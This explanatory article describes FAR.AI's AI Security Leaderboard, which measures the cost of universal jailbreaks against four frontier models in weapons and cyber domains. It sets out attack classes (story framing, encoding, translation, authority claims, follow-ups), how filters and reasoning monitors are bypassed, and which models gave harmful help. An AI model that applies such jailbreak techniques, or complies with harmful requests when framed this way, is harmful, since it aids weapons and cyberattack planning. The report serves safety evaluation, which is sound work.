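# FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard: what it costs to break the safeguards of frontier AI models

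## What did FAR.AI publish in July 2026?

The AI Security Leaderboard publicly ranks leading AI models by how hard it is to make them help with weapons of mass harm or with cyberattacks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit based in Berkeley, California, launched it on July 29, 2026 with results for four models: Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind, and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran. FAR.AI estimated in its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that breaking either one by the same method would probably cost more than $14,000. These sums express the work of finding a reusable attack with FAR.AI's own tools, not market prices.

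The release has three parts. The leaderboard is a website, which FAR.AI intends to update as developers release new models. The FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, sets out the attacks that every frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) should withstand, and the leaderboard shows how each model did against them. A technical report explains where the harmful test requests came from, how FAR.AI scored the answers and how it worked out the costs. FAR.AI posted the report to the preprint server arXiv in August 2026 and later revised it.

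The public version of the report leaves out operational details of the attacks that worked, so its readers cannot verify all of the evidence. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted copy before release so that they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. It offers the same copy on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers.

FAR.AI describes the evaluation as a floor. The techniques that break a failing model are ones that rival developers already block, and a model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the set tested.

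### The organization behind the ranking

Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins founded FAR.AI in 2022 and still run it, Gleave as chief executive and Berzins as president. Gleave has a doctorate in AI from UC Berkeley and worked at Google DeepMind, according to his profile page, *Adam Gleave*. He also sits on the board of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, according to *Adam Gleave*, a page by Schmidt Sciences, which funds him.

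Much of FAR.AI's research is red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. In January 2023 it published a way to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, by leading it into blunders. That December it reported that training OpenAI's GPT-4 on as few as 15 harmful examples, through a service that let customers adjust the model, could remove its core safeguards. The work closest to the leaderboard came in July 2025 with STACK, an attack that defeated layered defenses one layer at a time. According to FAR.AI's overview page, *Research*, STACK succeeded in 71% of catastrophic-risk scenarios where conventional attacks had never succeeded.

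FAR.AI also works for the companies whose models it ranks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that FAR.AI tests models before release for many frontier developers. Its consulting policy, part of *We are committed to transparency*, gives the terms. Where practical, FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates, because it reasons that a charity should not subsidize them, and it caps their share of its annual revenue at 10%. It may sign non-disclosure agreements covering unreleased models, so it often cannot discuss those results. It says it will never sign anything that limits its freedom to comment on publicly available models, which are the kind the leaderboard covers.

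The cap makes it hard for any one client to buy a good score. But a developer that had paid FAR.AI to attack its models before release would have had a chance to fix some of the weaknesses the leaderboard later tested, and the policy does not list clients. This concern is limited because FAR.AI built its attacks mostly from publicly known techniques, which any of the four companies could have collected and tested itself.

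FAR.AI leads a consortium that is building evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for the EU AI Office. It also collaborates with the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models.

Most of FAR.AI's money comes from philanthropy. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the principal supporters behind its 2025 commitments: Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. The AI Safety Fund is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Three of the four ranked developers are therefore indirectly linked to FAR.AI's funding, though FAR.AI did not break the total down by funder. Gemini got a bad result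 even though Google DeepMind is a member of the forum.

### Safeguards, layer by layer

Modern AI models contain a great deal of knowledge about chemistry, biology and computer security, and some of it would help someone plan an attack. Safeguards are the measures a developer puts in and around a model to keep it from giving such help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lists harmful actions as well as harmful information among the things safeguards should prevent, which matters now that models can operate software on a user's behalf.

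A well-defended system can stop a dangerous request at several points. First, an input filter, a program separate from the model, scans the user's message and can block it. If the message gets through, the model may still decline it because of refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to recognize and decline such requests. Most current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a reasoning monitor can halt the process if that reasoning shows the model preparing to help. Finally, an output filter checks the finished answer before it reaches the user.

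Each layer checks information that the others don't. An input filter checks a request before the model has answered it, and a user can spread a harmful purpose over several innocent-looking messages. An output filter checks the answer itself, but may miss dangerous content that is encoded or translated. The model's reasoning can reveal the purpose even when the wording of the request and the reply is disguised. Combining several independent layers, so that the safeguards can still work if one layer fails, is called defense in depth.

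Some developers add other safeguards. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Gleave described probes that look for signs of trouble in a model's internal computations, and monitoring that reviews the activity of whole accounts after the fact. He considers account bans weak for now because resellers make new accounts cheap.

### Why a reusable jailbreak matters more than a lucky one

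A jailbreak is an input designed to get a model to comply with a request that its safeguards should stop. Some jailbreaks work only once, on one question. These embarrass the developer but are of limited use to someone with a serious plan, because building a weapon or running an intrusion raises many technical problems, and the attacker needs usable answers to most of them. Xander Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, contrasted a one-off toxic reply with "a recipe you can use to consistently get out harmful, accurate information" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

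FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if the same method works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one risk domain. If an attacker's project raised twenty questions much like those in the test, a jailbreak at that threshold would get about fifteen answers, and one that works on a tenth of requests would get about two. With the weaker jailbreak, the attacker would have to keep improvising, and every refused attempt would give the developer another chance to notice the account. Attackers can also share a universal jailbreak with people who could never have devised it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram already trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can use AI models to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

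The industry has been moving toward a similar view. Ferreira (2026) reported in November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they apply and how easy they are to deploy. The proposal is modeled on the severity scores that security teams give to software flaws. A reusable method would rate well above a single lucky success on breadth and ease of deployment.

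Reusability is only part of what makes a jailbreak dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged cyber jailbreak that was narrow in scope. An attacker with one specific goal may need only one answer. Counting universal jailbreaks misses such cases, so a model with a count of zero could still have given an attacker the answer they needed.

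"Universal" also applies only within a single risk domain. FAR.AI tests five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (treated as one), explosives, and cyber. The first four are together abbreviated as CBRNE. A jailbreak has to reach the 75% mark within one domain, so one that works for cyberattacks may fail on biology. Gleave says the domains are scored separately because they correspond to different kinds of attacker. People who write ransomware seldom build bombs, so neither group needs a jailbreak that works in the other's domain.

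### Why the test covers only hosted models

All four models are hosted, meaning that they run on computers the developer controls and outsiders reach them over the internet. FAR.AI sent its requests through each company's API, which lets other software use a model directly. The developer can place filters and monitors on the model's inputs and outputs, so the test measures the model together with any such safeguards.

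The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download and run it. Of the layers described above, only refusal training is built into the weights. Filters and monitors are either not released or are optional extras that an attacker won't install. An attacker can also interfere with how the model generates text, or retrain it until it stops refusing. Davies said open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

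FAR.AI left open-weight models out of the leaderboard's first version while it works out a fair standard for them, and has promised a separate section. On the current leaderboard, these models would probably all rank at the bottom, so it would be hard to tell which developers had made a real effort. In *Security Stress Test*, published in May 2026, FAR.AI reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, in 98 to 100% of attempts in every domain tested. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that his team tries to break each leading open-weight model as it comes out, and that a few hours have always been enough.

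So the range from under $300 to more than $14,000 covers the better-protected part of the market, and a determined attacker can use a less-protected model instead.

### A yardstick that developers did not share

Developers were publishing safeguard results long before July 2026. According to FAR.AI, each company usually compared a new model with its previous version, in its own terms. Such comparisons can show real progress. Davies found, for example, that the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. But they don't tell a buyer or regulator whether a model is hard to break, or how it compares with competing models. The GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* also identifies the lack of an agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

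Companies also disagree about what counts as a serious failure. They grade reported jailbreaks themselves, often by criteria they keep private. Gleave said that one developer responded to what FAR.AI considered a severe universal jailbreak with "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap," while another treated the same kind of finding as a top-priority emergency. Such differences make companies' assurances about their own models very hard to compare.

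The podcast's notes call the leaderboard the first systematic, head-to-head evaluation of the misuse safeguards that developers ship, which is a little generous because some side-by-side tests already existed. In February 2026, FAR.AI had reported that the GPT and Claude models had come to refuse almost all requests to argue for extreme causes, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of them without a jailbreak. The leaderboard added deliberate attacks, with the same jailbreaks, harmful requests and definition of success for every model.

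## How were the models tested?

In each test, FAR.AI combined one harmful request with one jailbreak, sent the result to one model and scored the answer. It sent several hundred thousand of these prompts, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind the ranking, how they avoided testing every possible pairing, which would have been too expensive.

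### The requests

"Attacker goal" is FAR.AI's term for a harmful request before any jailbreak is applied. The test has 360 attacker goals, 72 in each of the five risk domains. Half come from the DeepHarm dataset, which contains technical questions whose answers would be dangerous no matter who asked. The other half come from Propensity, whose questions are less technical but make the harmful purpose clear.

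DeepHarm took more work because FAR.AI wanted questions that would still be harmful without a stated motive. Many harmful-sounding questions become ordinary once the asker's bad motive is deleted. FAR.AI's staff split each domain into six subdomains and wrote a short description and two sample goals for each. A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the open-weight model that FAR.AI had stress-tested in May, then produced 15 candidates per subdomain, or 450 in all. The same model rewrote them in up to three rounds to remove stated motives, innocent-sounding framing and padding. Three other open-weight models rated whether the candidates made technical sense and focused on misuse. FAR.AI used open-weight models because proprietary ones often refused to rate the questions. Staff settled the disagreements by hand and kept six goals per subdomain.

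FAR.AI then had outside specialists review these 180 goals, recruiting them through two companies, Nemesys Insights for CBRNE and Cyber Sierra for cyber. Two experts rated each goal on whether it was scientifically reasonable, whether it went beyond ordinary dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both legitimate and harmful applications), and whether someone could reword it innocently without changing its substance. If a goal failed on any of these, FAR.AI revised it as the experts suggested. The experts mostly agreed, but less so in chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial work and safety training. Even there, both reviewers usually rated a goal at least medium for viability and misuse.

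Propensity started from a 2025 collection by Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski, Gleave and two colleagues, which covered chemistry, biology and cyber. FAR.AI took only the examples marked as maximally unsafe. It used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to pick a varied selection and write similar questions for the two missing domains, then used the same model and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini to check the list for duplicates and technical nonsense. FAR.AI did not have outside experts review Propensity, reasoning that anyone can see what its questions are for.

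FAR.AI applies the 75% mark for a universal jailbreak to the two datasets together, which means a jailbreak must work on 54 of the 72 goals in a domain. DeepHarm supplies only 36 of them, so even a jailbreak that worked on every DeepHarm goal would also have to work on 18 of the 36 Propensity goals. Combining the datasets answers the objections that either would have raised alone: that a model tested on DeepHarm had merely answered a chemistry question a plant engineer might ask, or that real attackers hide their purpose, unlike the requests in Propensity. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that, because of the combined threshold, he does not accept dual-use ambiguity as an excuse for a model that fails.

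Gleave also said that developers may see little value in training a model to resist jailbroken questions that state the attacker's motive, because an attacker can usually reword a question to hide it. He thinks this argument is fair for a single narrow question but poor for a long project, where the purpose tends to show eventually. FAR.AI's test consists of short exchanges, so it can't measure how well a model detects a purpose that emerges over a long conversation.

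Before using any jailbreaks, FAR.AI sent each goal unchanged to each model ten times, and counted the goal as answered if at least one attempt got harmful help. No model answered any of the Propensity goals. Of the 180 DeepHarm goals, Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15, seven of them radiological or nuclear. All four developers' safeguards therefore already covered almost everything in the test, so the jailbreaks were responsible for any large amount of harmful help the models gave later.

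FAR.AI also asked each model to label every goal as harmful or safe. Of the 1,440 labels, 1,439 were "harmful". However, FAR.AI counted a blocked or refused question as a "harmful" label, which weakens this evidence because a model with very sensitive filters could get a perfect score without judging any of the goals.

### The attacks

Most jailbreaks combine several techniques. Timm and colleagues call each technique a primitive, and they collected 67, which fall into four classes:

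- 23 core strategies, which carry the request itself, for example inside a story or an unfinished document.
- 21 augmentations, which add persuasion or invented context around the request, such as a claim of authority.
- 17 transforms, which change the form of the text by encoding it, translating it or turning it into an image, so that a filter may fail to recognize it.
- 6 follow-ups, fixed messages that press for more after the model's first reply.

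A variant is a fully specified recipe with one core strategy, any compatible set of augmentations, at most one transform and at most one follow-up. FAR.AI allowed only one transform because models often can't interpret text that has gone through several.

Even with these limits, Timm and colleagues count hundreds of millions of variants whose parts fit together. If each of the 21 augmentations can be either present or absent, there are about two million combinations of augmentations alone. Multiplying by 23 core strategies, 18 options for the transform (17 or none) and seven for the follow-up (six or none) gives about six billion, though many of those combinations don't fit together.

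FAR.AI collected the primitives from published papers, code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers, and devised a few itself. It seldom copied a public prompt word for word, because developers quickly block the exact wording of any prompt that circulates widely. Instead, it used the idea behind the prompt to write a new version that would work with any request. Blocking only known wordings would therefore have helped a developer little in this test.

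FAR.AI ran 1,500 variants in two pools. It chose the first 1,000 at random, except that each core strategy got an equal share (about 43 variants). These 1,000 are less than one in 100,000 of the possible variants. The random pool represents an attacker who has the toolkit but doesn't know which techniques work, and the headline prices come from this pool.

One experienced red-teamer specified the other 500 by hand. This person also had to give each core strategy an equal share, about 22 variants, which kept them from filling the pool with a favorite. Within each share, they chose techniques with a good record and left out those they expected to fail. Gleave described much of this skill as common sense. An expert combines techniques that do different things, while a random draw may combine several that do the same thing. The expert did not tailor the pool to any model or domain, so it probably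 understates what a specialist could do against one target. It also reflects one person's habits, and another red-teamer might have picked a better or worse 500.

All 1,500 variants are static, meaning FAR.AI fixed them before the model answered anything. Follow-ups are static too, because their wording doesn't depend on the model's replies. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each response, changes the prompt and tries again. The main reason was cost, since an adaptive attack needs a long search against the live model, which is affordable for a handful of requests but not for hundreds with many variants. Gleave also pointed out that the test was meant only as a floor. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks do best against the most robust models, so their absence matters most for the two models whose safeguards held.

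FAR.AI sent every variant as a single user message in an ordinary chat, then sent the scripted follow-up if there was one. This seems to conflict with another part of the report, where Timm and colleagues describe primitives that act on the system prompt (standing instructions that a model gives more weight than a user's message) or on a faked history of earlier messages. The models had no tools and no multi-step tasks. A cyber jailbreak in this test therefore gets a model to give written help with an attack, and the results don't show whether the same model would carry out an intrusion itself.

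### Three rounds of elimination

Testing 1,500 variants on 360 goals with four models would take 2.16 million runs. FAR.AI instead tested in three stages, using cheaper early rounds to discard the failures. It tracked each of the 30,000 starting combinations of variant, model and domain separately, so a variant that did well against Grok 4.5 on cyber, for example, advanced only for that model and domain.

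In stage 1, each variant faced eight goals per domain, four from each dataset, and had to succeed on at least four of the eight. The survivors went on to stage 2, with 24 new goals per domain and a pass mark of 12. In stage 3 they faced all 72 goals in the domain, and those that succeeded on at least 54 counted as universal jailbreaks. (Elsewhere in the report the threshold is "greater than" 75%, which would make it 55.)

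In Stage 1, FAR.AI tried 1,500 variants on each of 40 goals, eight in each of five domains. That makes 60,000 runs per model, or 240,000 for the four models. FAR.AI also tested three earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, which would have added another 180,000 runs at the same rate.

A screen of only eight goals rarely rejects a good jailbreak by chance, because its pass mark is well below the final one. For a variant whose true success rate is 75%, the chance of succeeding on exactly k of the eight goals is C(8, k) × 0.75^k × 0.25^(8−k), where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k goals from eight. Adding this up for k from 4 to 8 gives 0.973, so the variant passes about 97% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for all three stages and for weaker and stronger variants. The calculation assumes that every goal is equally hard and that the results are independent,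 which is only roughly true.

| Stage | Goals per domain | Pass mark | Chance of passing at a true rate of 25% | At 50% | At 75% | At 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 11% | 64% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 24 | 12 | 0.7% | 58% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 72 | 54 | almost none | under 0.01% | 56% | 99% |

The early stages mostly remove variants that rarely work. A variant that works half the time has a better than one in three chance of reaching stage 3, where it almost certainly fails. The outcome is most uncertain for variants near the 75% threshold. A variant with a true success rate of exactly 75% passes the last stage only slightly more than half the time, so the number of universal jailbreaks would vary a little if FAR.AI repeated the experiment. A variant that works 85% of the time would be found almost every time.

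The 72 goals in Stage 3 include the 32 that the variant has already been tested on, which gives it only a small advantage. A variant that had barely passed both screens would have succeeded on 16 of those 32 goals. If it did no better on them the second time, it would need to succeed on 38 of the 40 new ones to pass.

### What counted as harmful help

Researchers used to score jailbreaks by checking whether the model's reply started with something like "Sure, I can help with that". Gleave says this no longer works, partly because of a method that OpenAI calls safe completions. A model trained this way answers the harmless part of a dangerous question instead of refusing outright, perhaps adding safety advice or a referral to licensed professionals. Its reply therefore looks cooperative even though it doesn't help an attacker.

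FAR.AI therefore had three automated judges score every reply from 0 to 1:

- The compliance judge rates how fully the reply helps with the harmful request. The reply needs at least 0.75.
- The relevance judge rates whether the reply addresses what the attacker asked for, also with a threshold of 0.75. Some jailbreaks distort the request so much that the model answers a different question.
- The rubric judge checks the reply against a list of harmful details written for that particular goal, and the reply needs to contain at least half of them. The threshold is lower because the lists are deliberately broad, and an answer can be dangerous without covering everything.

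A reply counted as a success only if it passed all three. A refusal or a safe completion should fail on compliance, and a confident but vague answer should fail on the rubric.

To write the rubrics, FAR.AI collected ten answers to each goal from the jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro and threw out those that weren't compliant enough. The same model extracted the important details from the rest, and FAR.AI merged these into one list per goal, sorted into harmful and harmless topics. Only the harmful topics count toward the score, so a model can't fail the test by giving safety advice. One weakness is that the lists depend on what DeepSeek-V4-Pro knew. A better answer that achieved the same goal by a different method could match few of the listed details and count as a failed attack.

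All three judges run on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. They use different criteria, but they are not as independent as three human reviewers would be, since the same error in interpreting a reply could affect all of them. GPT-5.4-mini is made by OpenAI, which also made one of the four models under test. FAR.AI checked the judges against human labels on 600 replies and found that they missed real successes far more often than they reported false ones, which makes the 75% threshold harder to reach than it sounds. The judges check whether dangerous instructions are specific, relevant and complete enough, but not whether they are correct.

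### How identical were the conditions?

FAR.AI used the same variants, goals, judges and pass marks for all four models, but the settings and dates varied, as the table shows. Its launch post describes these as "identical conditions". Output limits are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Model | Test week (2026) | Reasoning level, stage 1 | Reasoning level, stages 2 and 3 | Highest level available | Output limit |
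|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | July 13 | medium | high | max | 128,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 13 | medium | high | max | 128,000 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 13 | high | high | high | 30,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | June 29 | high | high | high | 8,192 |

The reasoning level controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Timm and colleagues say that a higher level generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, because the model has more room to detect a problem and a reasoning monitor has more to inspect. They call their high settings conservative because these test each model "near its most robust setting". That is true of the two models whose safeguards broke, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. High is the top level for both, according to xAI's documentation for Grok and *gemini 3.1 pro*, a page from the AI hosting company Replicate, for Gemini.

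It is less true of the two models whose safeguards held. OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-5.6 Sol*, lists two levels above high for that model, with medium as the default. Claude Fable 5 also has two levels above high, but its default is high, according to *Day 0 Support*, LiteLLM's guide for software developers. FAR.AI ran stage 1 at medium on both, which is the default for GPT-5.6 Sol but below the default for Claude Fable 5. It chose medium because both models had done well in pilot experiments. If any variant got through, FAR.AI planned to retest it at high.

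If more reasoning does make a model safer, this difference put the two winners at a disadvantage, and their safeguards still held. But a model that thinks less might also fail to decode a heavily disguised request, or give an answer too thin to satisfy the rubric. A variant that worked only at the high level would then have dropped out in stage 1, and FAR.AI would never have retried it. This is less of a worry because FAR.AI ran the earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at their second-highest reasoning levels from stage 1 onward, and their safeguards held as well.

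The highest output limit was almost 16 times the lowest. Timm and colleagues say they used the maximum each company's API allowed for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they kept the 8,192-token limit from the first week of testing, although Replicate lists a maximum of 64,000. A low limit can only hurt the attacker, because an answer that stops halfway may leave out details the rubric judge checks for. Any effect would therefore have made Gemini look safer than it is, but it was probably tiny, since Timm and colleagues found possible cut-offs in fewer than 0.1% of cases, with only a small part of the answer missing.

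The test dates are the only difference that could have worked against a losing model. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of June 29, along with the other three companies' latest models at the time. Grok 4.5 came out on July 8, according to Vercel's *Grok 4.5*, and GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, according to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum. FAR.AI tested both in the week of July 13, along with Claude Fable 5, and kept its earlier results for Gemini. The report's summary nevertheless gives all the results "as of the week of July 13th".

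A company can change the filters around a hosted model at any time without changing the model's name. If Google had tightened Gemini's filters in early July, the leaderboard would have made its safeguards look weaker than they were by mid-July. The timing may also have counted slightly against Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been public for only a few days, leaving their developers little time to fix weaknesses that users reported. Two weeks is enough to block particular jailbreaks, since filters are cheap to retrain. But Gleave estimates that developers need about a year to make safeguards reasonably robust, so a change in those two weeks is unlikely to have closed most of the gap between Gemini and the models that withstood the tests.

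## Which models held and which broke?

FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the counts from Timm and colleagues and the resulting rates. A variant counts once if it reached the 75% mark in at least one of the five risk domains. Brackets show 95% Wilson confidence intervals, which give a sensible range even when the count is zero.

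| Model | Random search (1,000 variants) | Expert-guided search (500 variants) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63, or 6.3% (5.0–8.0%) | 385, or 77% (73–80%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18, or 1.8% (1.1–2.8%) | 231, or 46% (42–51%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 (0–0.4%) | 0 (0–0.8%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 (0–0.4%) | 0 (0–0.8%) |

Someone drawing variants at random would need about 16, on average, to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with one or two from the expert's pool for either model. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the random results don't rule out a success rate of up to roughly one variant in 260 (0.4%).

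The intervals for Grok and Gemini don't overlap in either column, so Grok's worse result is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of variants. The intervals in the expert column are less reliable, because they are calculated as if the 500 variants were a random sample, but one person chose them deliberately.

Press coverage of the release gave totals of 448 jailbreaks for Grok (63 + 385) and 249 for Gemini (18 + 231). These totals combine the results of two searches, so they depend heavily on how many variants FAR.AI put in each pool. With 500 random variants and 1,000 expert ones, the same rates would have given Grok a total of about 800.

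A zero in the table means that no variant was reliable enough to count as universal, so a variant that worked on half the goals in a domain would not be counted. One check on the companies' earlier models suggests that even partial successes were rare. To test its automated judges, FAR.AI had people read 200 randomly chosen replies to jailbreak attempts, 100 from Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 from GPT-5.5. After a second review of the disputed cases, they found no successful jailbreaks.

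### Refusals without a jailbreak

Without a jailbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one of the 360 attacker goals, while Grok 4.5 answered 15 (4.2%). A buyer who compared only how often the models refuse plainly harmful requests would have rated GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini the same, but nearly half of the expert's variants broke Gemini and none broke GPT-5.6 Sol.

One success in ten tries was enough to count, so these numbers can include requests that a model almost always refuses. A model that gives harmful help on 5% of attempts has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40).

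The next table compares answers given without a jailbreak to the results of random search in each domain. Claude Fable 5 has no column because all its entries would be zero.

| Risk domain | Grok 4.5: goals answered without a jailbreak (of 72) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Models with a universal jailbreak in random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
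| Biological | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Radiological and nuclear | 7 | 0 | 0 | Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Explosives | 4 | 1 | 0 | Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Cyber | 3 | 0 | 1 | Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Where Grok complies with harmful requests without a jailbreak does not reliably show where it will break under attack. Without a jailbreak, it refused all 72 chemical goals in all ten attempts at each. Yet chemical is its cheapest domain to break by the sequential-attacker cost, which models an attacker who stops at the first universal jailbreak.

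Similarly, no model answered the Propensity goals, which openly state a bad purpose, without a jailbreak, but this advantage largely disappeared under attack. According to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution, the Propensity goals were barely harder to jailbreak than the technical DeepHarm ones. Stating a bad purpose is enough to make Grok or Gemini refuse in an ordinary chat, but a good jailbreak seems to prevent that refusal too.

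### What expert guidance added

Timm and colleagues say that expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search. It found about six times as many for Grok and thirteen times as many for Gemini. Since the expert had half as many variants, the success rate was 12 times as high for Grok and 26 times as high for Gemini.

The expert's knowledge helped about equally against Grok and Gemini, measured by the odds of success, which are the number of successes for each failure. Against Grok, the odds rose 50-fold, from 63 successes per 937 failures to 385 per 115. Against Gemini, they rose 47-fold, from 18 per 982 to 231 per 269. Gemini therefore kept the lead over Grok that it had in the random search. The success rate against Gemini grew by twice as large a factor as the rate against Grok, but mostly because Grok's rate had less room to rise before reaching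 100%.

The expert concentrated on a small set of effective techniques and left out many that random search included. FAR.AI measured each technique's effect by subtracting the success rate of the random variants without it from the rate of those with it. The five techniques that the expert favored most, relative to the random pool, all had a positive effect. Five that the random pool included but the expert left out had almost no effect or made the attack worse.

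Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert hit the same weak points as random search, only harder. Their evidence is a comparison of average attack success rates over ten combinations of model and domain (Grok and Gemini in five domains each). They ranked the ten combinations twice, once by the random variants' success rate and once by the expert's, and measured how well the rankings agreed with Spearman's rank correlation:

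ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of combinations and d is the difference between a combination's positions in the two rankings. The result can range from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for fully reversed ones, and it was 0.93. For ten combinations, the squared differences therefore add up to about 12, compared with 330 for a full reversal. Two swaps between neighbors and one swap between entries two places apart would give a sum of 12.

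Some agreement was almost guaranteed, because both models resist best in biology and Grok is generally weaker than Gemini. Any competent search would reproduce those parts of the ranking. Both pools also use the same 67 primitives and give each core strategy an equal share, so the expert could not discover a weakness that only some other kind of attack would expose. The narrower conclusion that cheap random testing is enough to locate the weak domains within this toolkit is still useful to developers, even though such testing badly underestimates how weak those domains are.

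### Results by domain

Random search broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in four of the five domains. In the fifth, biology, it found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

Timm and colleagues report that none of the expert's 500 variants was universal against Grok in biology either. The count for Gemini is very probably zero too, though the evidence is thinner. The report's cost tables show no universal candidate in biology for any of the models, but they model an attacker who tries candidates in random order. Gleave also told The Cognitive Revolution, without naming an exception, that FAR.AI had found "no universal jailbreaks" in biology. But he was explaining how Claude Fable 5's very broad biology restrictions protect it, so he may not have had Gemini in mind. The automated judges also missed real successes more often in biology than in any other domain, so a few jailbreaks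 may have gone uncounted.

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, took the biology result as a sign that Google and SpaceXAI know how to build strong safeguards but have not applied them everywhere. Gleave mostly agreed. He said developers started with biology and focused their voluntary commitments on it, while chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats may never have been anyone's top priority. He also thinks the line between safe and dangerous questions is clearer in biology. In chemistry, international conventions already name the weapons agents, and the sensitive part is manufacturing, which has many legitimate uses.

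The order of the remaining domains is less certain. The chemical domain is the easiest to break in both models by sequential-attacker cost, and cyber is the hardest of the four that broke. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* presents cyber as Grok's weakest domain, because jailbreaks there cost $24 on average, compared with $58 across all domains. If FAR.AI spent about a fifth of its Grok budget on cyber, those averages imply that about 30 of the 63 random jailbreaks worked there. The two rankings may differ because Grok's cyber jailbreaks are numerous but similar, and the sequential-attacker cost gives less weight to similar jailbreaks. Gemini's order is even less certain because it rests on 18 jailbreaks across four domains, and a few more in any one domain could change it.

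### How far one jailbreak reaches

Most of the jailbreaks from random search were universal in only one domain. The expert's pool contained many more that worked in at least three. Gleave said the widest worked in four domains, the most possible on Grok 4.5 because no jailbreak worked in biology. An attacker with one of these would have had reliable help in every domain where Grok's safeguards broke.

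Gleave thinks the expert's jailbreaks worked in more domains because people are good at recognizing general patterns, while an automated search tends to improve results in one narrow area. This may be true of searches that learn from their results, but FAR.AI's pool was random. A simpler explanation is that the expert's variants were stronger in every domain. Suppose a variant succeeds on 80% of goals in one domain and 60% in three others, and so counts as universal only in the first. If a better choice of techniques adds 20 percentage points in each domain, it counts as universal in all four, even though the gap between the first domain and the others is unchanged.

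Some jailbreaks also worked on both Grok and Gemini. Of the 500 expert variants FAR.AI tried on both models, 385 broke Grok and 231 broke Gemini, so at least 116 must have broken both, though not necessarily in the same domain. If success on the two models were independent, the expected overlap would be about 178. Timm and colleagues show that certain techniques raised the success rate on both models in every domain, while others helped in some domains and had little effect or lowered the rate in others. An attacker who finds a method that works on one of these models therefore has a fair chance of reusing it on the other.

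*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew out harmful information "across every domain we tested". The technical report contradicts this if the attack is a universal jailbreak, since $58 is the cost of developing one of those. On average, that sum paid for one variant that reached the 75% mark in at least one domain, and most such variants reached it in only one domain. No variant reached it in all five, because none reached it in biology.

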